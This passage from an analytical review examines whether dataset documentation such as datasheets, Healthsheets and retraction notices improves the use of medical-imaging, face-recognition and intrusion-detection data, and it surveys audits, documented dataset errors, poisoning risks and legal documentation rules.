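The project began with a survey and a review of existing standards, which together produced 30 draft items. It then used a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds and see revised wording in between. The first online round had 194 voters, the second had 106, and the third, which covered only one late proposal, had 71. The organisers would have dropped any item that at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude, but no item reached that threshold.

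That rule made removal very difficult, so most of the selection took place at a two-day meeting in Birmingham in June 2023. An item needed 70% of the votes there to stay, and the group had to reopen the discussion if 10% or more abstained. The 26 participants removed three items and added one, which left 29. The project's claimed reach of 58 countries includes people who looked at the drafts online, while the voters in the Delphi process came from 25 countries.

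Eighteen of the items are for dataset creators. They should describe where the data came from and which groups are missing, and say what share of entries for characteristics such as ethnicity are "unknown" or "other". They should also explain why data are missing, how devices measure groups differently, and who decided on the labels. Alderman and colleagues give the example of an algorithm for allocating health care that used past spending as a proxy for need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were.

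The other 11 items are for people who build or test health technology with the data. Before testing, they should identify the groups most at risk of harm. Afterwards, they should report how well the system works for each of those groups and look for other groups it serves badly. They should also compare the dataset's purpose with the product's intended use and explain what any difference implies. For the walk-in clinic, the developer would have to state that the training data came from emergency patients and explain why the model is still suitable.

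This division of labour is sensible because the hospital cannot foresee every product, whereas the developer knows its own. But the recommendations are voluntary, and users who can't meet an item are asked only to say so and explain. Laws and Cockburn (2025) report in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that regulators in Britain and Australia and a British research funder have acknowledged the recommendations, but that tools for putting them into practice are still lacking.

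Healthsheet alone would not satisfy the recommendations for dataset creators. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, divided those recommendations into 51 pieces of information and checked five documentation forms for each one. Healthsheet covered 29, the most of the five, and Data Cards covered 16. Thirteen were missing from all five, including the creators' competing interests and any bias introduced by labelling.

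In 2024, Heinke and colleagues also searched papers and GitHub for completed documents. They found about 260, of which 18 described health datasets: 11 datasheets, four Dataset Nutrition Labels, two Healthsheets and one Data Card. The search left out Hugging Face's dataset cards and would have missed documents kept inside companies. Even so, two Healthsheets in more than two years is very few. The effort required may explain this, since the researchers' own Healthsheet for a diabetes dataset took more than 15 people and over two months.

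### What audits of medical images found

Audits of skin and eye image datasets found that their creators often omit basic facts about patients. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 open skin-cancer datasets with 106,950 images. About 1% of the images had a recorded ethnicity and about 2% had a recorded skin type. Of those with a recorded skin type, only 11 showed brown or darker skin. A developer can't test whether a model works equally well on dark and light skin if almost no images have a recorded skin type. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2021) identified 94 open datasets of eye images and found that even summary figures for age, sex and ethnicity were poorly reported.

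In the largest audit, *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025), 30 observers examined 249 competitions held from 2018 to 2023, which set 458 tasks. In these competitions, teams try to get the best score on the same medical images. Researchers keep using the data for years afterwards, and at least one product cleared for use in the United States, the breast-screening system MammoScreen, grew out of a competition.

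| Information about the data | Share of tasks without it |
|---|---|
| How much annotators disagreed | 74% |
| Patients' sex | 70% |
| Eligibility criteria | 50% |
| Scanner or other device | 43% |
| Description of the study population | 41% |

Only 5% of tasks had a sufficiently detailed age distribution, and another 26% had partial information such as an average. General forms omit much the same information. The competitions did somewhat better on geography, since most at least named the country of origin, but coverage was uneven, with 70% of tasks using data from the United States and 1% using data from Africa.

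Reinke and colleagues found sufficiently detailed licence information for 59% of tasks. They looked more closely at 398 tasks with standard or interpretable terms, and only 20% had no obvious inconsistency. In another 20%, sources contradicted one another about the licence, for instance when a competition's website named one licence and its paper named another.

They judged a further 20% of the 398 tasks to be "pseudo-open", meaning that the organisers called the data open but restricted it in ways that contradicted this. In 13% of tasks, users had to register on a website before downloading the data. In 8%, the data had a licence but was no longer available, and in 5%, users needed the organisers' approval. Some tasks had more than one of these problems. Registration is a nuisance, but it hardly makes a dataset closed, and a list of registered users would let the organisers tell people about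 a correction. The contradictory licences are more serious, because a hospital's lawyers can't approve a product if they don't know which terms apply.

### Merged COVID-19 collections

Missing information about where images came from visibly harmed research on detecting COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Researchers trying to detect the disease from chest images had few scans of infected patients, so they combined small public collections from different places. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 of the resulting papers in detail and concluded that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Some of the papers had used "Frankenstein datasets", which were assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. A team could combine two of these without realising that they shared images, and then test a model on scans that had been used to train it.

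Some teams also took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a popular pneumonia collection of children aged one to five. The patients with COVID-19 were mostly adults. A model could therefore score well by telling children from adults, which is easy to do from the size and shape of the ribs.

An ordinary test can completely miss this kind of error. Suppose a merged collection takes 90% of its COVID-19 images from hospital A and 90% of its other images from hospital B. A model that has learned only to recognise hospital A's images will flag 90% of the patients with COVID-19 and clear 90% of the others. That sensitivity and specificity are the same as the pneumonia model's in the earlier example, and they look acceptable. But in use, the model will flag every patient at hospital A and none at hospital B.

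If a column recorded the source of each image, the developer could test the model on one hospital's images at a time and find the problem in minutes. Recording the children's ages would do the same for the pneumonia collection. A written warning about a shortcut is less useful here than a value attached to every image, because the developer can't use the warning to test for the shortcut.

There is good evidence that models took such shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that systems for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays relied on confounding features and failed at new hospitals. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues list the patient's position as one shortcut, since very ill patients are X-rayed lying down. Nobody can say how many of the failures better documentation would have prevented. The ages in the pneumonia collection were not hidden, and some researchers may have known them and gone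 ahead because they had no other data.

Merging has since become more popular. Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Project Imaging-X*, catalogued more than 1,000 open medical image datasets and built a website that helps people combine them, because large general-purpose models need far more images than any single collection holds. Their method begins by putting the datasets' descriptions into a common format, which should make the data's origins easier to trace but can't supply details the original creators never recorded, such as a scanner model or an age range. They acknowledge that merging without a good overview can reinforce existing biases.

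### Copies on Kaggle and Hugging Face

Copying a dataset can remove information that its creators recorded. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues searched Kaggle and Hugging Face for 30 of the most cited datasets, ten each of medical images, ordinary images and text. They found duplicates, vague licences and missing metadata. People who upload medical datasets often keep only the images and disease labels, which they need to train a model. They may leave out the patient's identification number, age and sex, the hospital or scanner, and the licence.

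Losing the identification number is particularly harmful because a developer then can't keep one patient's images together and can only divide the images between training and testing at random. Images of the same patient can end up in both sets, which allows the model to recognise the patient instead of the disease. If 80% of images go into training and a patient with two images has one in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other is in training. With three images per patient, the chance that at least one of the others is in training rises to 96%. When a three-dimensional scan is cut into dozens of flat slices, this overlap is practically certain.

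People who find medical images on Kaggle may not know to divide the data by patient, as medical researchers do. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that, of the more specialised sites that host medical images, only PhysioNet consistently collects detailed documentation. But PhysioNet isn't connected to the software libraries that most developers use, so the data that is easiest to get often comes with the least information.

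Getting later discoveries to users is also difficult. The follow-up, *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), reports that CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, was released without a datasheet. Some of its creators later helped to write a careful one, but the dataset's page doesn't link to it, so most users will never see it. The researchers propose a "living review", a public database that links each dataset to shortcuts, extra labels and corrections that other people have found. The first version links 16 datasets of skin and chest images to 24 such findings. The database depends on volunteers, and nobody yet checks what they contribute. It would also help only developers who think to look there, whereas a link on the CheXpert page would reach everyone who downloads from it.

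### One datasheet from 2026

AMPLIFAI is a set of 590 liver CT examinations for training models to recognise liver cancer. Kulkarni, Shah and colleagues published it in *AMPLIFAI* (2026) with a complete datasheet that follows the original datasheet questions. Radiologists grade liver lesions on a standard scale called LI-RADS. Grade 5 means "definitely" liver cancer and allows doctors to diagnose it without a biopsy, so a wrong answer from a model could have serious consequences.

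Several answers in the datasheet would help a clinical developer a great deal. It names the hospitals, which are in the United States, Canada, Poland and China, and gives dates for most of the scans, the oldest from 2002. It lists the annotators and their experience, from a radiologist in training to one with 39 years in practice. It also explains that they corrected outlines drawn by a model, so a developer can consider whether the model's mistakes influenced the radiologists.

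The most valuable answer in the AMPLIFAI datasheet is that the annotators graded using only the main criteria, which a developer could not find out from the images. In practice, radiologists also adjust a grade using secondary signs, so a model trained on AMPLIFAI may grade differently from a good radiologist even when it has learned its labels perfectly.

The datasheet also includes a table of grades, in which only six of the 590 cases have a lesion graded as definitely or probably benign. Two of these are in the validation set, which developers use to check a model. A model that misjudges three out of four benign lesions would still have a one in 16 chance of getting both right. Anyone who wants a model to spare healthy people unnecessary treatment therefore needs other data.

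Other answers are much less useful, and some conflict with the rest of the document.

| Question | Answer | What the datasheet shows elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Is any information missing? | "All instances are complete" | 166 cases have no scan from before the contrast injection and 139 have no delayed scan |
| Does it identify subpopulations? | No | Nothing about patients' age, sex or ethnicity |
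| Does it contain sensitive data, such as health data? | No | Every case is a scan of a patient examined for liver cancer |
| Could its composition affect future uses? | No | Very few benign lesions, and grades that ignore secondary signs |
| Do third parties restrict the data? | No | Four source datasets, whose licences it does not list |

The delayed scan matters because it is one of the two scans in which radiologists look for signs of cancer such as "washout", where a lesion turns darker than the liver around it. A developer who relied on the answer about missing information could build a model that requires a scan many cases don't have.

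The account of exclusions is detailed but doesn't add up. It traces the dataset from 796 cases down to 590, but it reports that 230 cases from two of the sources remained after the first exclusions, when those sources began with 202. Perhaps one figure counts patients and the other counts visits. Nine answers, including the one about consent, refer the reader to the publications on the source datasets. Readers also need those publications to learn that two of the sources, with 244 of the final cases, consist of patients who went on to have a particular treatment for liver cancer. Those patients are a poor guide to people who come for screening.

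The creators clearly took care over this datasheet, and it is better than the documentation that comes with most medical images. Most of the good answers are about the creators' own work, while the weak ones tend to be where the form allows a "No" or where someone else has the information. Healthsheet would have helped with some of the weak answers, since it requires details of the inclusion criteria and the devices. This datasheet mentions "different scanner vendors" without naming any.

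AMPLIFAI is licensed only for non-commercial research, and its creators warn against using it to diagnose patients. A company could still use the datasheet to learn what a suitable dataset would need to contain.

### Has documentation changed a decision?

None of these works reports a case in which a datasheet, a Healthsheet or a similar document led someone to choose different health data, redesign a study or call off a deployment. That is weak evidence that it never happens, because none of them looked for such a case. Rostamzadeh and colleagues asked people what they would do. Heinke and colleagues surveyed 29 people who create or use health data. In most of the ratings collected from users, the users judged the forms useful, but the survey did not ask for an example of a changed decision. The audits examined what creators had written but did not track what readers did with it.

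AMPLIFAI comes closest. Its creators describe two of their four sources as well documented and standardised, and these supplied about 85% of the final cases. Based on the starting figures, about 85% of the cases in each of those two sources remained after exclusions, compared with just over 40% in the other two. Good records probably helped, since the team used information stored with each scan to work out when it was taken. But the team excluded cases mainly because they lacked the necessary scans or the scans could not be aligned, and better documentation would not have changed that.

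The algorithm that used spending as a proxy for need is a clearer case of a changed design. Once researchers had shown that it underestimated how ill Black patients were, reformulating it could reduce the bias. However, they found the problem by analysing the algorithm's results, and no dataset document had contained a warning about it. The case supports the idea that knowing what a label measures can improve a system, but it also suggests that an independent test may be a more dependable way to find this out than documentation.

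The evidence is firmer that missing documentation doesn't stop researchers from using a dataset. Many built prediction models on the undocumented stroke and diabetes datasets from Kaggle.

STANDING Together's recommendations for dataset users could make it easier to tell whether documentation changes use. A developer who followed them would have to record how a dataset's purpose differed from the product's, and the implications of the dataset's limitations. If enough developers published these records, researchers could compare them with the original documentation and see which warnings had led to a change.

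## Face recognition and cybersecurity data

Few developers publish which warnings changed their plans, but face recognition researchers name their datasets in their papers, so others can check whether people stop using a dataset after its creators withdraw it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) did this in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, sampling nearly 1,000 papers that cite any of three datasets or versions derived from them.

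### Three datasets of faces and people

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), released in 2007, contains photographs from Yahoo News articles. Researchers use it to test whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. Its creators issued no licence and described no intended use beyond the study of face recognition.

Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016. It holds about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. The researchers called these people celebrities and did not ask for their consent. In *Microsoft Celeb*, Harvey (2021) found journalists, academics and critics of surveillance in the dataset. The licence permitted only non-commercial research and forbade users to share the data or anything derived from it.

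DukeMTMC, also from 2016, consists of video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus. Its creators wanted to test systems that follow people from one camera to the next, and named surveillance as one possible application. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), they did not have the consent of the people they filmed.

In spring 2019, Harvey and the *Financial Times* reported that companies with ties to mass surveillance were using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. Both datasets soon disappeared from their official websites. Peng and colleagues date the removals to April, but *Data and its (dis)contents* gives 2 June for DukeMTMC.

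### How the study traced use

Peng and colleagues listed 54 datasets of faces and people and chose three to study. They chose LFW for its many citations and long history, and the other two because they were the most cited of the retracted datasets. In December 2020 they used Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, to collect papers citing the three datasets or their best-known derivatives. One researcher then read a sample of these papers, spread across the years of publication, and recorded whether each used the data and, if so, which version.

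| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 114 | 179 | 152 |

(The study's own summary gives 179 for MS-Celeb-1M and 114 for DukeMTMC, but its detailed counts make sense only if those two figures are the wrong way round.)

Fewer than half of the sampled papers used the data they cited, so counting citations would greatly overstate use. The papers were hard to classify because authors often describe their data vaguely. In 42 of 446 cases, the researcher could not tell which dataset a paper meant or whether it had used one.

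### Use after retraction

Papers published in 2020 still used both retracted datasets, mostly through versions that other people had made.

| How papers from 2020 in the sample used the data | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Model already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |
| Total uses | 73 | 54 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so the totals for 2020 would be roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M. The true numbers are probably higher, since the researchers kept finding derivatives not on their list. They also looked only at academic papers, not products.

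DukeMTMC-ReID accounts for 63 of the 73 DukeMTMC uses. Its creators cropped images of individual people from the original video so that others could test whether a program recognises the same person on different cameras. This cropped dataset stayed online after the original went offline. People most often used MS-Celeb-1M through a model that somebody else had already trained.

These figures show that use of the data continued after the retraction, but not that researchers defied it. A paper published in 2020 may describe work from before April 2019, and some authors may never have heard of the retraction. Others needed the data to compare their results with earlier ones. One student who asked on Reddit for a copy of DukeMTMC explained that every paper on the thesis topic used it.

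No later study appears to have repeated the count, but copies are still easy to find. Google Dataset Search lists a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M on Kaggle, updated in December 2024.

A later paper, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M, and found no machine-learning system that used them. This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, but derivatives and trained models usually have their own names, so this search would miss most of them.

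### What derivatives add and what they lose

Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets, including six families of trained models. They judged that 21 made a new and ethically sensitive application possible. One added masks to the faces in LFW so that programs could learn to recognise people who cover their faces. Seven added labels such as gender or race. A datasheet released with the original datasets could not have described these uses, because other people invented them later.

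Repositories that shared trained models often omitted the dataset's terms of use. The study found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and only three repeated its non-commercial limit. Of the other 18, nine had a permissive licence and nine had no licence, which meant nobody had permission for commercial use. Peng and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe all 18 as carrying commercial licences.

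Derivative datasets did better at keeping the non-commercial limit. All four available DukeMTMC derivatives kept it, as did four of the seven from MS-Celeb-1M. The Duke licence required people who adapted the data to keep the same terms. Microsoft's licence banned redistribution, so anyone who shared a derivative had already ignored it, and the licence disappeared along with the website. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a licence should set terms for adapting the data, even if the creator would prefer that nobody did.

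Someone who checks the original sources can restore a usage restriction that was lost as data or models were passed on. The maintainers of UniFace, a collection of face-recognition models on Hugging Face, warn on its page that a model's permissive licence may not settle how the model can be used. They checked the original projects and found that one allows only non-commercial research with its cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M and with models trained on it. They name the models this probably affects.

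### Surveillance companies and a military university

Harvey went through research papers one by one and mapped more than 100 that used MS-Celeb-1M. The users included SenseTime and Megvii, Chinese companies that critics link to the surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang. One SenseTime paper described software that infers a person's race and the size of their nose and chin. Huawei researchers used the dataset in 2018. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Asia used it with colleagues from China's National University of Defense Technology, which the military controls.

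This is strong evidence of who had the data, because the users disclosed it in their own publications. It is weaker evidence of what went into products, because a company can train an experimental model on MS-Celeb-1M for a paper and sell one trained on other data. It also doesn't prove that every company broke the licence, because "non-commercial research" may cover a corporate laboratory's published work. Harvey calls it highly likely that Megvii holds a faceprint of everyone in the dataset, which goes further than the evidence supports.

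Researchers continued to use MS-Celeb-1M openly after Microsoft withdrew it in April 2019. The organisers of a face-recognition competition scheduled for that October, with prize money from Huawei, offered cropped faces from the dataset as a 25-gigabyte download. In November, Microsoft's own researchers published a paper that relied on the dataset.

### What the retractions achieved

A retraction can work by making data unavailable or by persuading people not to use it. Peng and colleagues found no remaining source for the original DukeMTMC video, and only one sampled paper from 2020 used it. This is a useful result because full video is easier to turn into new derivatives than cropped pictures are. MS-Celeb-1M, however, reappeared on a file-sharing site within about two months. Harvey said in an article carried by BusinessDay that a data set can't be made to disappear.

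Neither retraction did much to persuade researchers to stop using the data. Microsoft told journalists that it had removed the site "because the research challenge is over", which gives nobody a reason to delete a copy. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper, writing that the team had broken the university's research rules by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. But the dataset's website stopped working, so researchers who went there would have found no explanation.

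The creators of Tiny Images, a collection with offensive labels, handled their retraction better. They left a notice on the website asking people to stop using the data and delete their copies. *Papers with Code*, a site that linked papers to datasets, showed a warning against using Tiny Images, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024).

Some researchers do act on dataset withdrawals. *NEVIS'22* (2022), a benchmark built from 30 years of image datasets, tried to exclude all withdrawn datasets and promised to remove any withdrawn later. But a clear label does not always prevent further use. A 2021 survey, *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems*, marks MS-Celeb-1M as retracted and, in the same table, links to an unofficial copy. The link was meant to let others repeat published experiments, a reasonable aim that conflicts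 directly with the retraction.

### The warning on Labeled Faces in the Wild

LFW's managers never withdrew the dataset, but in autumn 2019, 12 years after its release, they added a disclaimer to its website. The disclaimer says that nobody should use LFW to conclude that an algorithm is suitable "for any commercial purpose", and explains that the dataset represents many groups of people poorly.

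A high overall score can hide a high error rate on a small group. The standard LFW test consists of 6,000 pairs of photographs. Suppose that only 60 of those pairs show people over 70, and a program gets six of them wrong and everything else right. Its overall score is 5,994 ÷ 6,000, or 99.9%, and a buyer who sees only that score cannot tell that the program fails on one in ten pairs of older people.

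Companies had been using LFW in this way for years. Peng and colleagues looked at old versions of the website and found that commercial systems accounted for 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. They also found four companies advertising their LFW scores, including one that claimed 99.88%.

The disclaimer is accurate, specific and easy to find on the official page, which makes it better than most of the documentation covered in earlier sections. But it has no legal force, and a customer reading an advertisement has no reason to visit the dataset's website. Peng and colleagues did not compare advertising before and after the disclaimer, so its effect is unknown. It would probably have helped more if it had been posted around 2014, when commercial results began to dominate.

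### Proposals for standard retraction notices

Dataset creators have no agreed way to withdraw a dataset. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* cites a review of six well-known retractions, three of which came with no stated reason. Notices for the other three appeared in scattered places such as news articles and laboratory websites.

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) propose a standard procedure for withdrawing datasets in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*. Creators would publish their reasons, a timetable, a plan to limit disruption, a way to appeal, and rules for anyone who still needs access. Conferences would check submissions for withdrawn data, and a central archive would keep the withdrawal notices. Peng and colleagues add that a notice should appear wherever the dataset or a derivative is available.

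That last request is the most important, because 72 of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC in the 2020 sample went through derivatives. It is also the hardest to meet, because there is no systematic way to find all of a dataset's derivatives, and its creators don't control the pages where other people host them. A hosting platform could help by showing the notice on every dataset that lists a retracted dataset as its source, but this would miss copies that don't list their source.

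A withdrawal notice should at least keep the documentation online after the data is removed. When the two websites closed, the official copies of the licences disappeared too, and people who still held the data could no longer look up the terms they had agreed to. A permanent page with the datasheet, the licence and the reason for withdrawal would cost very little. It would also help researchers who need to study models built on the data, without giving anyone the photographs.

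### What users of cyber-defence data need to know

Nobody has traced the use of cyber-defence data the way Peng and colleagues traced the use of face data. The evidence consists mainly of reports of errors, counts of how often papers name each dataset, and untested proposals.

The best-studied cybersecurity datasets are for intrusion detection, or spotting attacks in network traffic. Each record is usually a "flow", which summarizes one connection between two computers with details such as its duration and the number of packets sent. The label marks the flow as normal or as a particular kind of attack.

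If the city hospital from the earlier sections wanted to train an intrusion detector for its own network, its security team would first need to know when the training traffic was recorded, because attacks and ordinary use both change quickly. Reviewers still find new studies that use NSL-KDD, a dataset based on traffic from 1998.

The team would also need a description of the test network. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) surveyed 89 datasets and found that 60% model networks of fewer than 100 machines. Only 17% contain purely real normal traffic, because recordings from working networks raise privacy problems. Most of the rest use scripts or traffic generators to imitate people at work. Simple generators produce monotonous traffic that is easy to tell apart from an attack, so a detector can get an excellent score and then fail on the more varied traffic of a hospital's doctors, visitors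 and medical devices.

The team also needs to know how the creators produced the attacks. If they ran one tool with one setting, a detector may learn that setting and miss the same attack when the setting changes. Finally, the team needs to know who or what assigned the labels. A label means something different if an expert assigned it after examining the traffic than if a program applied it to everything sent from a certain address during a certain hour.

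*Network Intrusion Datasets* recommends that documentation include the exact times of attacks, the settings of each tool and any known faults. It calls documentation one of the most important and most neglected parts of a public dataset. It also warns against relying on documentation alone, since even well-documented datasets have had wrong timestamps and labels.

Malware datasets need similar information. Anderson and Roth's *EMBER* (2018) describes about a million Windows programs, with labels that depend on how many antivirus products flagged each one. A test limited to programs on which the products largely agree leaves out the disputed ones, which are the hardest to classify. Dates matter too, because if a developer splits old and new malware at random, the detector trains on some samples that are newer than those in its test, which could never happen in real use.

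### The errors in CIC-IDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created CIC-IDS2017 to fix problems in older datasets. The institute recorded five working days of traffic on a test network, with 14 kinds of attack, and published about 2.8 million flows. Many researchers took the dataset's quality for granted because their models scored well on it.

In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the raw traffic and the source code of the tool that had converted it into flows. They found mistakes at almost every stage of the dataset's creation.

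The largest error came from a misunderstanding of how connections end. Under the internet's TCP rules, each side signals when it has finished, and the connection closes only after both have signaled, but the tool closed the flow at the first signal. The few packets that followed became a second, meaningless flow with the same label as the first. These leftover flows made up 25.9% of the dataset, and about half of the flows for some attacks.

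Suppose a test set contains 1,000 attacks, each of which produces one real flow and one leftover. A detector that flags every real flow and no leftovers catches all 1,000 attacks but scores 50%. Another detector might score higher by learning some accidental feature of the leftovers, without being any better at finding attacks.

The creators labelled every flow between the attacker's and the victim's addresses during a certain period as an attack, whatever it contained. Many of these flows carried no data from the attacker, so no attack took place in them. The published times were also imprecise, and Engelen and colleagues had to adjust them before they could reproduce the labels. One attack was meant to overwhelm a web server by holding connections open, but it instructed the server to close them.

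Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows and released a corrected version. Better documentation would have exposed some of the faults, such as the labelling rule, but not the TCP error, because the creators didn't know they had made it. But Engelen's team chose this dataset partly because its creators had been so open about how they made it, publishing a paper, a description of the data, the raw traffic and the code. Without these, nobody outside could have found the mistakes.

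### Did researchers switch to the corrected version?

Several corrected versions now exist. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) describes one from 2022 that also fixes mislabelled port scans and duplicated traffic. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues extended the checks to the institute's 2018 dataset.

Many researchers kept using the original version. *Network Intrusion Datasets* examined 45 papers published at leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset, used in about 13 of them (29%), and most of these used the version with the known errors. But papers from 2020 and early 2021 appeared before the correction, and some later authors may have wanted to compare their results with older ones, as the student on Reddit did.

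CIC-IDS2017 remains popular. It was among the most used datasets in *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), a review of intrusion detection research, and the most used in *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), where 11 studies used it. These counts give little information about which versions the studies used, and the dataset's name alone does not identify the data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared papers that used CIC-IDS2017 and found that no two had the same mix of attacks, because authors had merged or dropped different categories.

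Some researchers have switched to the corrected version. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, started from it and followed its creators' advice to treat attempted attacks as normal traffic. He then removed another 384,774 flows, about 18%, that were exact duplicates or identical flows with different labels. That left only 104 distinct web-attack flows, 32 of them for testing, so one mistake changes the web-attack score by about three percentage points. Users of the corrected data still need to be told about the duplicates, the conflicting labels and how few distinct web-attack flows it contains.

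Users of a dataset do not automatically learn of corrections to it. A community catalogue of intrusion datasets partly remedies this. *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (2024) shows that the catalogue's entry for the 2018 dataset lists the report on errors beside the original paper. Like the database of corrections for medical images, the catalogue helps only people who think to check it.

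### Adding security questions to datasheets

Besides containing errors, training data can be open to poisoning, the security term for deliberate tampering by an attacker. For example, an attacker can relabel some attacks as normal so that a detector learns to ignore them.

Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature and concluded that datasheets and model cards largely leave security out. She proposes four additions to the datasheet:

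- Under motivation, does the dataset's purpose make an attack more likely, as it might for finance or law enforcement?
- Under preprocessing, did the creators take steps against attacks, such as screening the data for tampering?
- Under uses, is there a list of known successful attacks on the dataset and of malicious access to it?
- Under maintenance, will there be security updates, and how often?

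The question about past attacks is the most useful, because the answer gives users facts they cannot find in the files. The first question is much weaker, because a creator can answer it with a yes or no, which Gebru and colleagues rewrote their questions to avoid. None of the four questions would have uncovered the faults in CIC-IDS2017, which were honest mistakes.

Appel has not tested the questions, and she acknowledges that the people who fill in a datasheet may not know the answers and may then leave gaps or write something false. She cites interviews in which 24% of machine-learning practitioners had not heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about. She suggests a trial in which an organisation makes the questions compulsory for some of its staff. Testers would then attack systems built with and without the questions and compare how often the attacks succeed. This trial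 would measure security rather than opinions about the form, which is more than most designers of documentation have proposed.

### Official guidance on origin and tampering

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*. They advise organisations to record where their data came from and how it has changed, and to use cryptography to detect tampering.

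The basic tool is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. If someone changes a single label, the hash changes completely. The hospital could publish the hash of its pneumonia dataset, and anyone who downloaded a copy from Kaggle could recalculate it and compare. But an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash, so the agencies also recommend digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

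Hashes are especially valuable for datasets that consist of links, such as LAION's. An image can change after the creators have checked it if the domain in its web address expires and somebody else buys that domain. Carlini and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that someone could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. A hash stored beside each link would let users reject any image that had changed, although they would also lose images with harmless changes, such as a new size.

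These methods protect a dataset from changes but do not make it correct. An exact copy of the original CIC-IDS2017, errors included, would pass every check. The original hash also does not match a derivative, because cropping or relabelling produces a new file, so whoever makes the derivative has to record the source and sign the result. The guidance is voluntary, and there appears to be no public count of how many dataset creators follow it.

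### Can documentation help an attacker?

Appel raises the objection that attackers can read public documentation too. A list of the attacks in a detector's training data also reveals which ones are missing, and an attacker targeting a hospital could try those first. Zaro found that detectors that caught more than 99% of familiar attacks caught, on average, between 23% and 76% of a type left out of their training, depending on the model.

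The usual proposal is for creators to publish most of the documentation and restrict the sensitive parts, as biosecurity researchers suggest for some pathogen data. The security industry already does something similar with malware. For EMBER, Anderson and Roth released measurements of the programs but not the programs. For *SOREL-20M* (2020), Harang and Rudd released about 10 million real malware samples after altering them so that they would not run. A skilled person could undo the change, though someone with that skill can usually get malware elsewhere.

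The objection matters less when the data is already public. Anyone can download CIC-IDS2017 and count the attacks in it, so describing them reveals nothing new. The danger is greater when a company documents private data used to build a detector that is in use, especially if the document lists unfixed weaknesses. It makes sense to share that list only with customers who have signed an agreement.

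Restricting access to a dataset also keeps out people who would find its mistakes. Engelen and colleagues needed the raw traffic, the tool's code and the labelling rule to find the errors in CIC-IDS2017. If its creators had withheld any of these as too sensitive, defenders might still be unknowingly training models on leftover packets from closed connections. The recording date, test network layout and labelling method would help an attacker very little, so creators have no good security reason to leave them out.

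## Legal and conference requirements

The security agencies' guidance on tampering is voluntary, like nearly all the documentation covered so far. Partnership on AI (2026) was about half right when it called 2026 the year transparency duties would start to be enforceable, in *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST*. The European Union gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models, and a California law took effect. But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, Colorado replaced its AI law before it applied, and the US government repealed a documentation rule for clinical software.

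| Rule | Who must write | Who can read it | Applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Regulators and some outside assessors | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's provider | Anyone (summary only) | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The same |
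| California, AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Anyone | Since 1 January 2026 | None named in the law |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers of decision-making tools | Businesses that use the tools | From 1 January 2027 | Action by the state attorney general |
| US certified health software | Software developers | Hospital and clinic staff | 1 January 2025 to 28 December 2026 | Loss of certification |
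| US medical devices | Manufacturers | The regulator, with a summary for the public | Now | Refusal to allow sale |
| NeurIPS datasets track | The dataset's creators | Reviewers, then anyone | In full since 2026 | Rejection of the paper |

Only the NeurIPS rule applies to the people who made the dataset. The other rules apply to companies that build something with it, and those companies may have no way to find out how someone else collected the data.

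### High-risk systems in the European Union

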